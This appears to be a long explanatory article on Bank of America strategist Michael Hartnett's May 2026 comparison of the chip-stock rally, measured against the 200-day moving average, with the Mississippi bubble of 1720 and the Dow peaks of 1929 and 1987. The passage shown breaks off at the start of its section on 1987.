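# Michael Hartnett's comparison of the 2026 chip-stock rally with 1720, 1929, 1987 and 2000

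## Hartnett's comparison and how its measure works

By May 2026, enthusiasm for artificial intelligence had pushed chip shares to record prices, and investors were already arguing over whether the boom was a bubble, meaning a rise that takes prices well above what later profits justify. Michael Hartnett is the chief investment strategist of Bank of America and the lead author of its weekly client note, the "Flow Show". In the issue dated 14 May 2026, he pointed out that an index of semiconductor shares stood 62% above its average price over the previous 200 trading days. In market records going back to 1700, he found only two peaks with comparable readings, both followed by a collapse: the French stock market in 1720, at the height of the Mississippi bubble, and the American Nasdaq index in 2000, at the height of the dot-com bubble.

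The index is the PHLX Semiconductor Index, known by its ticker symbol, SOX. It tracks thirty US-listed companies that design chips, make them, or build chipmaking equipment. They include Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Micron, as well as foreign companies such as Taiwan's TSMC. Larger companies carry more weight, within limits that stop one or two from dominating. The companies depend on much the same cycle of orders, so their shares tend to move together, and the SOX rises and falls more sharply than the S&P 500, the usual gauge of the US market, which tracks about 500 large American companies.

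### The strategist and his record

Hartnett advises the bank's clients on how to divide their money between shares, bonds, commodities and cash. The Flow Show reports how much money went into and out of each during the week. He adds charts, historical parallels and recommendations, and writes in a clipped shorthand.

Hartnett's record as a forecaster is mixed. He correctly predicted the 2022 fall in share prices, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BofA Strategist Sees Big Stock Rally, Then Big Collapse* (2023), and in June 2023 he expected a large rally and then a large collapse, as in 2000 or 2008. The rally came without the collapse. The S&P 500 rose 24% in 2023, a year in which he was broadly bearish, according to Bloomberg's *BofA's Hartnett Says Stock Rally Is Moving Closer to Sell Signal*. In March 2024 he saw a "bubble mentality" in the big American technology companies and in cryptocurrencies.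 Advisor Perspectives' *Markets Showing Signs of Bubble on Big Tech, Crypto Surge* (2024) lists the four things he checked for signs of a bubble: prices, the pace of their moves, valuations, and how few assets were rising.

Hartnett may call a rally a bubble without advising investors to sell. His team once studied ten equity bubbles since the start of the twentieth century and found an average gain of 244% from trough to peak. The largest technology shares had gained 223% at that point, and Bloomberg's *BofA's Hartnett Says Magnificent 7 Stock Bubble Is Still Growing* reported that the team concluded investors should position for further gains.

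### What the note of 14 May contained

Bank of America writes the Flow Show for its clients, and most people know the May issue only through press reports. A Chinese research library provides the opening text and lists the issue under a Chinese title, *流动的盛宴*. In that text, Hartnett, Shelekhina and colleagues (2026) described the SOX as "remarkably trading 62% above 200dma" (the 200-day moving average) and called this comparable only to the French and Nasdaq peaks.

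Other measurements support this figure. On 13 May, Advisor Perspectives' *Parabolic Semiconductor Rally Is Pricing In 2028 Already* (2026) measured SOXX, a fund that holds a similar basket of chip shares, at the same 62% above its 200-day average. *Flying on Semiconductors*, from the research firm ByteTree, found 65% for the SOX itself. The gap had widened quickly from its late-April peak of 48.3%, reported in MarketWatch's *This Is The Most Critical Question Facing U.S. Investors Right Now*.

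Along with the reading, Hartnett listed four signs: exponential price action, market concentration, collapsing volatility, and "stocks bossing bond yields higher". He wrote that together they explained why everyone's base case had become a melt-up, a rapid rise in prices in which people buy largely because they fear missing further gains.

The claim about prices is well supported. MarketWatch reported that the SOX was up 32.3% in April with a few days left in the month, on course for its best month since February 2000, when it rose a record 50.4%. Interactive Brokers noted a 70% rally in under six weeks. Evidence of concentration is also easy to find. ByteTree counted $14.6 trillion of chip stocks in the S&P 500's total value of $65 trillion, more than a fifth, and observed that the proportion of companies beating the world index kept shrinking.

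Collapsing volatility is harder to accept as a warning. Volatility is the size of a market's typical day-to-day moves, and Bank of America's derivatives strategists have used low volatility as evidence that AI shares are not in a bubble. They examined nine bubbles over the past hundred years, from the Dow in 1929 to a fashionable technology fund in 2021, and found that volatility consistently rose as each one developed. Goldstein's *Volatility suggests AI is not in a bubble* reports that they considered rising volatility the missing element in the case against AI shares. Unless Hartnett's "vol" behaves differently from theirs, low volatility cannot be evidence both for and against a bubble, and the bank's historical record favours the derivatives team.

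A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so yields rise when bond prices fall. Rising yields usually push share prices down, because they make bonds more attractive and reduce what distant profits are worth today. In the spring of 2026, however, shares and yields rose together. Hartnett described a "boom loop" built on household wealth, noting that American households' shareholdings had gained $4 trillion in value since January, after gaining $10 trillion in 2025. Tickmill's *Institutional Insights* (2026), a broker's summary of the note, explains that higher share prices make households richer, so they spend more, which supports company profits, and those profits draw more money into shares. This spending also adds to inflation, and investors who expect inflation demand higher yields.

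By mid-May the yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 4.5% and the thirty-year yield had passed 5%, a level Hartnett had earlier called "the Maginot line". His precedents are Japan in 1989, where yields rose 2.3 percentage points as the boom ended, and the United States in 1999, where they rose 2.6 points. Both figures come from GMT8 Press' *For 30 years, US bonds have failed to hold*, a translated Chinese report. The note was less one-sided than its coverage. Hartnett and colleagues observed that the Nasdaq and ten-year yields were climbing together, as they had in 1999 but also in 2009, when a long rise in share prices began. They said some of the price movements resembled either the start or the end of a cycle.

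Hartnett thought that "bull capitulation", the point at which the last doubters give in and buy, would probably be complete within the next few weeks. He judged early June "ripe for taking some off table", meaning selling part of a holding after a large gain. This advice was not a forecast that chip shares would crash, and he attached no target price to it. He also named dates on which the mood might turn. Tickmill lists an OPEC meeting on 7 June, the opening of the football World Cup on 11 June, President Trump's eightieth birthday on 14 June, the G7 summit on 15 June, and the Federal Reserve's first interest-rate decision under its new chair, Kevin Warsh, on 17 June.

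Most of the case for selling had little to do with the chip reading. Part of it was how much investors had already bought. The bank's private clients held a record 65.7% of their $4.5 trillion in shares and a record low of 9.8% in cash. The Bull & Bear Indicator, the bank's gauge of investor optimism on a scale from 0 to 10, had risen from 7.2 to 7.6, and Hartnett thought it could reach 8, the sell signal, within two weeks. The signal is contrarian, treating widespread optimism as a reason to sell (Fortune, 2025). The gauge had given a sell signal 16 times since 2002.

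The rest of Hartnett's argument concerned inflation. US consumer prices in April were 3.8% higher than a year before. Over the past century, by Hartnett's count, the S&P 500 fell an average of 4% in the three months after inflation crossed 4%, and 7% in six months. He expected inflation above 5% by the November elections unless the recent monthly rises of 0.4% slowed; twelve such rises compound to 4.9%. Msika's *BofA's Hartnett says US stock market ripe for profit-taking in June*, Bloomberg's account of the note, covered the June advice, the inflation figures and the clients' record shareholdings, but omitted the 62%. A reader could reject the comparison with 1720 and still accept the recommendation to take profits in June.

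### The table of past peaks

The note supported the comparison with a table of earlier market peaks. The table has been reported only piecemeal outside the bank. Hartnett and colleagues named France and the Nasdaq in their opening text but gave no numbers. The percentages for those two peaks come from secondary accounts, which agree with each other but may well share one source. The 35% average for past bubbles comes from GMT8 Press.

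| Market and date | Distance from 200-day average |
|---|---|
| France, 1720 | 73% |
| SOX, 14 May 2026 | 62% |
| Nasdaq Composite, March 2000 | 55% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average, 1929 | not reported |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average, 1987 | not reported |
| Average of past bubble peaks | 35% |

The two blank rows matter because readers would expect to find the Dow in such a table. It is the oldest of the well-known American share indices, and it peaked shortly before the two most famous crashes in US history, in 1929 and 1987. Published accounts of the note give no figure for either year, so Hartnett's table may not include the Dow at all. His phrase "comparable only" implies that any Dow readings were well below the Nasdaq's 55%. The 35% average also suggests this. If it is a simple mean that includes France and the Nasdaq, the table must contain more than those two and the two Dow peaks,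 because otherwise the Dow readings would have to average 6%, which is far too low for the end of a boom. If the table has ten episodes, the eight besides France and the Nasdaq would average about 28%.

That estimate is close to an older figure from the same team. Bloomberg reported that the ten bubbles in the team's earlier study ended with prices a mean of 29% above the 200-day average. Adding France in 1720, at 73%, would raise the mean to 33%, so that one episode could account for most of the increase from 29% to 35%.

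The rows are also not fully comparable. The row for France in 1720 is labeled with a modern index, the CAC All-Tradable, so it must rest on reconstructed prices. The row for 2000 uses the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of companies listed on that exchange, although the SOX already existed and was rising faster. The historical rows record peaks, which people could identify only afterwards, while the 2026 figure was the reading on the day Hartnett wrote.

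### How the measure works

A 200-day moving average is the mean of the last 200 daily closing prices. Each day the newest price enters the calculation and the oldest drops out, so the average moves slowly and smooths over the daily noise. Many on Wall Street use it to follow the long-term trend. The distance from it is

D = P/MA − 1

where P is today's price and MA is the moving average. If an index stands at 162 and its average at 100, D is 62%. The arithmetic is not symmetrical: to get from 162 back to 100 the index has to fall by 38%.

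Suppose a price stays at 100 for 168 trading days and then climbs in a straight line to 170 over the next 32. The average over all 200 days is about 105.8, because the climb took up so few of them, and the price ends about 61% above that average (170 / 105.8 = 1.607). The example is close to what happened, since the market's low on 30 March 2026 came exactly 32 trading days before the date of Hartnett's note, and Interactive Brokers observed the same 70% gain.

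A price can also reach the same reading through steady growth. Because steady growth pulls the average up too, a price that rises by a constant percentage each day must increase about 2.9-fold in 200 trading days to end 62% above its average. That is roughly half a percent each trading day for more than nine months. Gains of 70% and 190% can therefore produce nearly the same D. D measures how far the latest prices exceed those of the preceding months, so it is a poor guide to the size of the whole boom.

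The shorter 50-day average helps separate the two cases. The price ends 38% above that average in the example of the sudden climb, but only 14% above it with steady compounding. Advisor Perspectives reported that the SOXX fund was 34% above its 50-day average, so the extreme reading of May 2026 came mainly from a few weeks of very fast gains.

A high reading can also disappear without a crash. If the price that jumped to 170 stays there, each day a 170 replaces an old price of 100 in the average. The distance shrinks from 61% to 21% after 100 days, and to about 3% after 168. StockCharts' *Semiconductors Explode Higher* made this point about the SOX when the distance was 48%, saying the excess could "correct through time", as it had between October and March.

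The formula does not include profits. Suppose two chip indices both follow the path from 100 to 170, and expected profits rise by 70% in the first but stay the same in the second. D is 61% for both, but relative to expected profits the first index is no more expensive than before, while the second is 70% more expensive. To tell them apart, an investor needs a valuation measure such as the forward price-earnings ratio, which divides the share price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. Hartnett's 2024 marks of a bubble included valuations, but the four signs he set beside the SOX reading in May 2026 did not. Elsewhere in the same text he praised the technology companies' "fab" earnings per share. A moving average cannot show whether those earnings justified the prices, which was the main dispute of that spring.

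### Allowing for volatility

Some indices reach high readings more easily than others. When ByteTree found the SOX 65% above its average, it found the world index of developed markets 9.6% above its own. It called the SOX reading extreme and the world reading not extreme. The gap is partly due to the chip rally and partly due to what the indices contain. The SOX holds thirty companies in a single volatile industry, while the world index holds companies from every industry in many countries, whose ups and downs partly cancel out.

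A rough adjustment for volatility is to divide each reading by the standard deviation of the index's returns over a year. Assuming, for illustration, that this is 35% for a chip index and 15% for a broad one, the SOX reading of 62% becomes 62/35, or about 1.8. A broad index would reach the same score at 27% from its average. On ByteTree's figures, the SOX was nearly seven times as far from its average as the world index before the adjustment, and about three times as far after it.

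The correction can change the order of the table. If a past peak with the average reading of 35% belonged to a broad index with volatility of 15%, its score would be 2.3. An index with the Nasdaq's reading of 55% and volatility of 25% would score 2.2. Both scores are higher than that of the SOX in May 2026, so on these assumptions the chip rally was less unusual for its own market than either peak, although its raw percentage was higher.

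Measuring D against volatility has a statistical basis, because chance alone moves D further when prices are more volatile. Suppose daily price changes are independent and all have the same standard deviation. The latest change affects D almost in full, since it separates today's price from 199 of the 200 prices in the average. A change from 100 days ago counts for half, and one from 199 days ago for almost nothing. The squares of these weights add up to about 66, whose square root is about 8.1, so chance alone typically moves D by 8.1 daily standard deviations. A year has about 252 trading days, so annual volatility is the square root of 252, or 15.9, daily standard deviations. D's typical random movement is therefore about half of annual volatility.

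This is about 18 percentage points for the chip index in the example and about 8 for the broad index. A reading of 62% is therefore about three and a half times the typical variation in the SOX, and would be about eight times the typical variation in a broad index. These multiples can't be read as probabilities, because markets produce large moves far more often than a bell curve would predict, and because share prices drift upward over time, which keeps D slightly above zero even in quiet years. Steady growth of 10% a year, for example, puts an index about 4% above its 200-day average.

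The score also depends on the period used to measure volatility. Daily moves may be much larger than usual during a boom, so using volatility from that period can lower the score. At 50% volatility, the SOX reading of 62% scores 1.2 instead of 1.8. Using a long period before the boom avoids that problem, but the industry may have changed since then, and France had hardly any share market to measure before the 1720 boom.

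## France in 1719 and 1720

The French share market of 1720 consisted almost entirely of one company. John Law, a Scottish financier, ran that company and the bank that issued the country's paper money, and in January 1720 he also became finance minister. People at the time called his scheme the System, and historians call its rise and fall the Mississippi bubble, after the company's colony in the Mississippi valley.

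### How Law's System worked

War debts gave Law his opportunity. When Louis XIV died in 1715, the French state owed about 2.8 billion livres, roughly a year's national output, and its taxes left too little to pay the interest. In *Government Equity and Money*, Velde (2003) uses decrees, company records and contemporary price lists to trace Law's response.

Law began by opening a private bank in Paris in May 1716. Its notes entitled the holder to a fixed weight of silver coin, which protected people when the king changed the value of the coinage, as French kings often did. The government told its tax collectors to exchange the notes for coin on demand, and later accepted them for taxes. The state bought the bank in December 1718, when 39.5 million livres of notes were in circulation, and Law continued to manage it for the king. From January 1719 the bank issued notes for a sum in livres, without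 specifying how many coins that meant.

The trading company followed in August 1717. It had a monopoly on trade with Louisiana, a vast territory with about 500 colonists, and it offered 200,000 shares at 500 livres each. Buyers paid in government notes, which the company accepted at face value. Government debt was then selling for about half its face value, so a share effectively cost around 250 livres. Even so, the sale took more than a year, and the king ended up with 40% of the shares.

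Over the next two years, Law's company took over the tobacco monopoly, the French companies trading with Senegal, India and China, the royal mints, and finally the collection of most taxes. It paid for much of this by selling new shares in installments. In the largest sale, in September and October 1719, each share cost 5,000 livres, due in ten payments. A buyer who missed a payment lost the share and whatever he had already paid, but owed nothing more.

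Each installment certificate therefore worked like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a set price. Suppose a buyer had paid the first 500 livres toward a 5,000-livre share, and the share then rose to 9,000. He still owed 4,500, so his certificate was worth at least 4,500, nine times what he had paid, although the share had gained only 80%.

The company made that sale to take over the state debt. On 27 August 1719, it agreed to lend the king 1.2 billion livres, soon raised to 1.6 billion, at 3% interest. The king would use the loan to pay off his bondholders, who had been earning about 4.5%. The treasury gave them drafts on the company, which the company accepted as payment for its new shares. It sold 300,000 shares at 5,000 livres each, enough to absorb 1.5 billion livres of debt. At half that price it would have needed to issue twice as many shares, so Law had a strong reason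 to keep the price high.

### How the company supported its own shares

Law kept the share price high with banknotes. In October 1719 the company ordered its treasurer to buy any share offered at 5,000 livres, and it lent money to shareholders against their shares. In late December it opened an office that bought and sold shares at prices the company posted each day. By mid-February 1720 the company had bought 800 million livres' worth of shares, about 16% of its market value, and had added the same amount to the money supply.

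Law ended support for the share price on 22 February, and it dropped from 9,925 livres to 8,500 by 1 March. He gave in on 5 March and reopened the office at a fixed price of 9,000. Anyone who thought the shares too expensive could exchange them for notes at that price, and many did. By late May the company had spent another 1.2 billion livres buying 27% of its own stock, and the notes outstanding had grown to 2.1 billion livres from 769 million at the end of 1719.

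To make people hold all this paper, Law restricted the alternatives. A decree of 27 February banned anyone from owning more than 500 livres in gold or silver coin, and in March he announced a plan to remove all gold and most silver from circulation. The decrees did not apply to foreign merchants, and the exchange rate showed that the notes were already losing value against silver.

On 21 May 1720, Law tried to shrink the System in an orderly way with a decree that would cut the share price from 9,000 to 5,000 livres and the notes to half their face value, in monthly steps ending in December. Public anger forced the government to withdraw it within a week, and the regent for the ten-year-old Louis XV briefly put Law under house arrest. The shares fell by 17% between 20 and 27 May, and by another 45% in the next four days, according to *Price momentum and the 1719-20 bubbles* (Condorelli, 2018).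 Law returned to office in June and spent the rest of the year trying to retire the notes. He fled France in December.

The state converted most of the remaining paper back into government bonds, leaving the debt burden close to its level before the System. After adjusting for share exchanges and changes in the currency, Velde finds that a surviving share was worth roughly 270 livres, about as much as in the spring of 1719. That implies a fall of about 97% from the peak.

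### The share price, by date

In the winter of 1718–19, the shares traded at less than half their original face value of 500 livres, which popular accounts often give as the starting price in January 1719. In the preface to an unfinished book that grew out of his study, Velde complained that no earlier work contained a correct price series. Daily quotations survive only from August 1719, so for the months before that he had to collect scattered prices from letters, memoirs and later histories.

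| Date | Price in livres |
|---|---|
| May 1718 | 250 |
| 10 November 1718 | 238 |
| 12 December 1718 | 180 |
| 6 February 1719 | 237.5 |
| 10 May 1719 | 500 |
| 17 June 1719 | 650 |
| Mid-July 1719 | 1,000 |
| 26 July 1719 | 1,960 |
| 26 August 1719 | 3,600 |
| 9 September 1719 | 5,350 |
| 5 October 1719 | 5,000 |
| 29 December 1719 | 9,413 |
| January 1720 | 10,000 |
| 1 March 1720 | 8,500 |
| 5 March to 21 May 1720 | 9,000 (fixed by the company) |
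| 20 June 1720 | 5,216 |

The date of the peak is uncertain. Velde puts it in January 1720, while Condorelli, who added further archival prices to Velde's series, puts it on 25 December 1719. This difference of a few weeks greatly changes the reading in Hartnett's table.

### Where the 73% could come from

No published account of Hartnett's note explains who extended the CAC All-Tradable index back to 1720. The most likely source is Global Financial Data, a Californian company that sells historical market data. Its French series begins in 1718, and in *France and the Four Horsemen of the Market* its chief economist, Bryan Taylor, reports a rise of 4,101.64% from 30 November 1718 to 31 January 1720. If the peak was 10,000 livres, the starting price was 238, which is the price Velde gives for 10 November 1718, so Taylor and Velde seem to have used much the same price quotations.

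Taylor describes the French data as "at least monthly", and every turning point he lists for the eighteenth century falls on the last day of a month. The series for those years is probably monthly, in which case nobody could have calculated a true 200-day average from it. It also contains only one stock, so the "French market" in Hartnett's comparison was in effect one company. According to Condorelli, only shares in Law's company traded in Paris between September 1719 and May 1720, although Velde found a few 1719 prices for a rival tax-collecting company. Law's company remained the main one traded there until 1787, according to Global Financial Data's *An Index for the First Two Centuries of Stock Markets*.

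Neither a straight-line rise nor steady compounding puts the final price 73% above its 200-day average. A straight-line rise from 500 to 10,000 livres over 200 days averages about 5,250, so the final price is 90% above the average. With steady compounding, the average is only about 3,170 and the final price is 215% above it. A 73% gap requires an average of about 5,780. A straight climb followed by about 22 days at 10,000 would produce that average, and such a pause is plausible because the company was supporting the price that winter.

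The dated prices allow a closer test. A London newspaper adds one more, reporting the shares at 1800 on Saturday 18 November 1719, which means 9,000 livres if read as a percentage of the 500-livre face value. If all these prices are joined with straight lines and the 10,000 peak is placed at the end of January, where Taylor puts it, the distances from the average are as follows. The columns assume different day counts because nobody knows whether the maker of the series counted calendar or trading days, or how many trading days he assumed in a week.

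| Date of reading | 200 calendar days | 200 trading days, six a week | 200 trading days, five a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December 1719 | 86% | 113% | 151% |
| 31 January 1720 | 53% | 75% | 106% |

The reading could therefore be near 73% at the end of January if the market traded six days a week, or around 10 January if the average covers 200 calendar days. With only month-end prices, a ten-month average gives about 103% and a seven-month average about 48%. The sources don't show which method Hartnett used. The method affects his ranking, because two of these versions put France below the SOX reading of 62%.

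The highest reading of the French boom was far above 73%. On 10 May 1719, when the share cost 500 livres, it was already at least 75% above its 200-day average, and it then rose twentyfold. An investor who sold when the share was as far above its average as the SOX was in May 2026 would have sold almost at the beginning of the rise. By 9 September the gap was about 345% on the calendar-day measure and higher on the others, yet the price was only about half its eventual peak. The gap then shrank through the autumn, even as the price nearly doubled, because the average was catching up.

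The 1720 episode is a poor guide to timing because readings of about 75% occurred both near the start of the run-up and near its end. The French run-up does not mean that chip shares had a similar rise ahead of them.

### A modern momentum gauge applied to 1719

Condorelli reached a similar result with a different tool. The relative strength index, or RSI, compares a share's average daily gain with its average daily loss over about 14 days:

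RSI = 100 − 100 / (1 + G/L)

where G is the average gain and L the average loss. If gains average three times losses, the RSI is 75. Traders call a share "overbought" at 70 or more, meaning that it has risen so steadily that they expect a reversal. Unlike the distance from the 200-day average, the RSI can never exceed 100, and Condorelli chose it because this makes very different markets easier to compare.

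Condorelli found that the Mississippi share's RSI stayed above 70 for 98 days in a row, from 17 June to 22 September 1719, while its price rose by 785%. The longest such run for the Dow Jones Industrial Average between 1896 and early 2018 was 34 trading days, in 1915. The French figure is uncertain because part of the run falls before daily quotations begin, and filling the gaps between scattered prices with a smooth climb removes the losing days that would have lowered the RSI. Condorelli also counted some series in calendar days. But even the well-documented part of the run, from August to late September, is longer than the Dow's record.

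For each boom, he then added up how far each day's reading exceeded 70. The totals were close, at 1,432 for the Mississippi share, 1,586 for the Dow from 1923 to 1929, and 1,425 for the Nasdaq from 1994 to 2000. Condorelli asked whether all major booms might fall in a range of 1,100 to 1,600. The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because the French boom lasted about a year and the two American ones about six. For each point of its total, the Mississippi share rose almost ten times as much as the Dow, and Condorelli admitted he did not know how to interpret this.

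More usefully, he found that momentum was strongest in the middle of the boom in almost every market he studied, including the Dow in the 1920s and the Nasdaq in the 1990s. Two-thirds of the French total had accumulated by 22 September, when the price was half its peak. On 25 December, his date for the peak, the RSI was 65.86, below the overbought line.

People at the time also found the market hard to judge. In early November 1719 the Duke of Chandos, an English investor, wrote that he expected a sudden collapse, though not soon, and planned to sell before the end. The share price rose for weeks more and was then propped up for months.

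### Was it a mania?

The best-known account is Charles Mackay's nineteenth-century book on popular delusions, which grouped the episode with alchemy and fortune-telling. Reference works still tend to explain it similarly. EBSCO's *Financial Collapse of the John Law System*, for instance, attributes the collapse to rampant speculation and the excessive issue of shares and notes.

Some economists think the investors of 1720 had better reasons than Mackay allowed. Goetzmann's *Bubble Investing* (2015) summarizes his research with colleagues on the booms in London and Amsterdam that followed the French one. They compared companies and argued that the booms rested on real prospects: growing Atlantic trade, new forms of marine insurance, and the public company itself as a way to finance business. This evidence is hard to extend to France because comparing companies can show which businesses investors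 valued most, but Paris had only one important share.

Velde instead asked what the French company could have earned. If a dividend d grows forever at a rate g, and investors want an annual return r, the share is worth

P = d / (r − g)

Law announced a dividend of 200 livres a share and believed that his System would bring interest rates down to 2%. If the dividend never grew, a share would then be worth 200 / 0.02, or 10,000 livres, which was the price at the peak. The arithmetic was sound, but both the dividend and the interest rate were doubtful.

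The dividend was too high because Law left out the shares held by the king and those the company held as security for loans. Velde estimated likely annual revenue at 75.5 million livres, almost two-thirds of it interest from the king. That is about 125 livres for each of the 600,000 shares. The 2% interest rate was also optimistic. Judging by French government debt and the trading company that survived the System, investors would pay about 15 times annual income, which makes a share worth 1,875 livres. On that basis the market price was about five times too high.

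Velde then tries assumptions more favorable to Law. If the System had lowered French interest rates to the Dutch level of 3%, a dividend of 125 livres would justify a price of about 4,200 livres, and the shares would still have been overvalued by a factor of about two. Adding permanent growth of 1.5% a year brings the value to about 8,300, close to the fixed price of 9,000. But Velde points out that no European country had both such low rates and such fast growth before the industrial revolution. He accepts that, under very optimistic assumptions, the scheme might have worked at around 5,000 livres, the price at which Law sold the shares that replaced the state debt.

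So the prices were too high even by a generous estimate, but the buyers were not necessarily irrational. Velde thinks that from January 1720 at the latest, the price reflected Law's policy and little else. Someone who bought a share at 9,000 livres in March 1720, knowing that the company would buy it back at the same price, took more risk on the banknotes than on the company.

The eightfold rise in the share price between mid-June and early September 1719 is harder to explain this way, because the company had not yet promised to buy shares at a fixed price. Law had advertised his confidence that spring by buying options on the shares, and Velde believes that Law was already secretly supporting the price. But there is little evidence of large purchases in those months, and the prospect of quick gains on shares bought in installments probably caused much of the rise.

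### What has a counterpart in 2026

Law's System shared some features with the 2026 rally. Investors in 2026 can buy call options on chip shares and, like holders of his installment certificates, make a large profit from a small payment. Both markets were also concentrated, though Paris was much more so. Chip companies made up more than a fifth of the S&P 500's value by ByteTree's count, while one company was practically the whole market in Paris. In both periods, rising share prices led to further rises. In Hartnett's "boom loop", this happens through household spending and company profits. In France the link was much more direct, because the company's bank created money that the company used to buy shares.

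No chip company can do this. Many companies buy back their own shares, but they have to pay with profits or borrowed money, which can run out. Law could pay with notes from his own bank, which the government required people to accept. He could also limit people's right to hold gold and silver instead, and he set the price at which the company bought its shares. The executives of Nvidia and Intel have none of these powers, and the Federal Reserve, which controls the supply of dollars, does not own either company's shares or guarantee a price for them.

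The difference affects the 73% reading, because Law's company was managing both the share price in the numerator and the prices in the last weeks of the moving average. It also affects how a fall begins. In the spring of 1720, heavy selling left the share price at 9,000 livres but increased the supply of banknotes, so the pressure appeared first in the exchange rate. Holders of chip shares, by contrast, have to sell to other investors, so when too many want to sell at once, the price falls the same day.

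## The Dow before the crashes of 1929 and 1987

The Dow Jones Industrial Average is much broader than the one-company Paris market of 1720. Since 1928 it has tracked 30 large American companies, weighted by share price rather than by size. It closed at a record 381.17 on 3 September 1929 and at another record, 2,722, on 25 August 1987, and it crashed within two months of each peak. At both peaks, the Dow was much closer to its 200-day average than the SOX was in May 2026.

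### Readings of 18% and 21%

An exact reading requires 200 daily closes. MeasuringWorth's *Daily Closing Values of the Dow Jones Average in the United States* lists them back to 1885, but month-end closes are enough for a good estimate.

| Close | 1928–29 | 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|
| End of November | 293.4 | 1,914 |
| End of December | 300.0 | 1,896 |
| End of January | 317.5 | 2,158 |
| End of February | 317.4 | 2,224 |
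| End of March | 308.9 | 2,305 |
| End of April | 319.3 | 2,286 |
| End of May | 297.4 | 2,292 |
| End of June | 333.8 | 2,419 |
| End of July | 347.7 | 2,572 |
| Peak | 381.2 (3 September) | 2,722 (25 August) |

In 1929 the New York Stock Exchange also opened on Saturdays, so 200 trading days took only eight months, and the average at the peak covered almost exactly the year to date. If the typical price in each month was midway between the closes at its start and end, the Dow averaged 309 in January, 317 in February, 313 in March, 314 in April, 308 in May, 316 in June, 341 in July and 364 in August (which ended at 380.3). The mean of these is 323, and

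381 / 323 − 1 = 18%

By 1987 the exchange had a five-day week, so the 200 days before the August peak began around 10 November 1986. The same method, with each month weighted by its trading days, gives an average of about 2,241:

2,722 / 2,241 − 1 = 21%

Using daily closes might change either figure by a point or two, but it could not bring either near 62%. That would require an average of about 235 in 1929 and 1,680 in 1987, and the Dow closed above those levels on every day of both periods.

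The 1987 reading may seem low beside the Dow's 44% gain since the start of the year, as counted by The New American, because almost a third of that gain came in January. By late August, most of the prices in the average already included the January rise.

Both readings are also well below 35%, the average for past bubble peaks in Hartnett's table. Adjusting for volatility narrows the Dow's gap with the SOX. With the volatilities assumed earlier for a broad index and a chip index, the Dow scores 1.2 in 1929 and 1.4 in 1987, compared with 1.8 for the SOX.

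### Borrowed money and the crash of 1929

The Dow rose sixfold in the eight years before the 1929 crash, from about 63 in August 1921. Radio, cars and electric power were changing the economy, and many companies were earning more. But investors were also borrowing heavily to buy shares. According to *10 Biggest US Stock Market Bubbles Ranked* (2026), they could buy "on margin", putting down as little as 10% of the price and borrowing the rest from a broker, who held the shares as security.

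With 10% down, an investor could buy $1,000 of shares with $100 of his own money. A 10% rise in the shares would double his money, and a 10% fall would lose all of it. As the price dropped, the broker would demand more cash before the money ran out, and would sell the shares if the customer couldn't pay. Those sales pushed the price down further and led to more demands on other customers. By the autumn of 1929 many brokers had raised the down payment to 40% or 50%, but even a customer who had paid half would lose 46% of his stake if prices fell by 23%.

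Investment trusts, which raised money from the public to buy other companies' shares, added more debt. Some bought shares in other trusts. If a trust had financed half its holdings with debt, a 10% fall in those holdings would cost its shareholders 20%. Shareholders in a second trust that had borrowed in the same proportion to buy shares in the first would lose 40%.

Prices drifted down from early September 1929. Heavy selling began on Thursday 24 October, and the worst came the following week. The Dow fell 12.8% on Monday 28 October (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2017) and almost 12% more on Tuesday, a two-day loss of 23%. It closed at about 199 on 13 November, roughly 48% below its peak ten weeks earlier.

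### Were shares overpriced at the peak?

On 15 October 1929, nine days before the panic, the Yale economist Irving Fisher said that shares had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau", in the version TradingView quotes. The remark ruined his reputation as a forecaster. Although he failed to foresee the crash, economists still disagree about whether he was wrong about what shares were worth.

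In *The Stock Market Bubble of 1929* (1991), J. Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer argued that shares were too expensive. Their evidence came from closed-end funds, which issue a fixed number of shares and invest the proceeds in other companies. In 1929 investors were paying far more for many of these funds than the market value of the funds' investments. Optimism about American business cannot explain this premium, because an optimist could have bought the same investments directly for less. De Long and Shleifer used the premium to estimate how far enthusiasm had inflated the whole market, and concluded that leading shares were at least 30% above their fundamental value in late summer.

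Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott agreed with Fisher in *The 1929 Stock Market* (2004). They estimated the value of everything American corporations owned, including intangible assets such as patents and know-how, and allowed for taxes on profits and dividends. By their estimate, shares were cheap even at the peak.

Each argument has a weakness. People who overpaid for funds may have been unusually gullible or may have trusted the funds' managers too much, and in either case their mistakes would not show how others valued ordinary shares. McGrattan and Prescott could not observe intangible assets directly, so they inferred them from profits. If profits in the late 1920s were higher than companies could sustain, this method would overstate what the companies were worth. The fund prices are more direct evidence, and they make it hard to believe that buyers in 1929 were valuing everything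 soberly.

But even De Long and Shleifer's estimate explains only part of the Dow's loss of nearly 90%. A price 30% above fundamental value has to fall by 23% to reach it, and the Dow fell that much on 28 and 29 October alone. Stocks must have been overpriced by far more than 30%, unless the value of the companies also fell.

### How the crash became a far deeper fall

After the 1929 crash, the Dow climbed back to 294 by April 1930. It then fell for more than two years, reaching 41.22 on 8 July 1932, 89% below its peak. An investor who bought near the November 1929 low would still have lost 79% by then.

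Bank failures caused much of the economic damage. The United States had no federal deposit insurance, so people who doubted their bank had good reason to withdraw their savings before others did. Banks that feared a run called in loans and sold bonds to raise cash. Businesses lost their credit, and the bond sales pushed down prices, which weakened other banks that held the same bonds. When a bank failed, its customers lost some or all of their deposits and spent less. Prices and wages also fell while people's debts stayed the same in dollars, so debts became harder to repay and more banks got into trouble.

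Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), blamed the Federal Reserve for letting this continue. The US money supply fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933. They argued that the Fed could have prevented most of that fall by buying government bonds on a large scale, which would have put cash into the banks. Instead, in October 1931 it raised its lending rate from 1.5% to 3.5% within about a week, to stop gold leaving the country after Britain abandoned the gold standard.

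Unemployment eventually reached 25%, and the Dow did not return to its 1929 high until November 1954. Ordinary shareholders recovered their losses in less than those 25 years, because they also received dividends, which the index leaves out. The events that deepened the fall from 48% to 89% happened after the market peaked, and many of them depended on later decisions by officials.

### Rising bond yields in 1987

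The second run-up began in August 1982 with the Dow at 777. Over the next five years the index rose to three and a half times that level.

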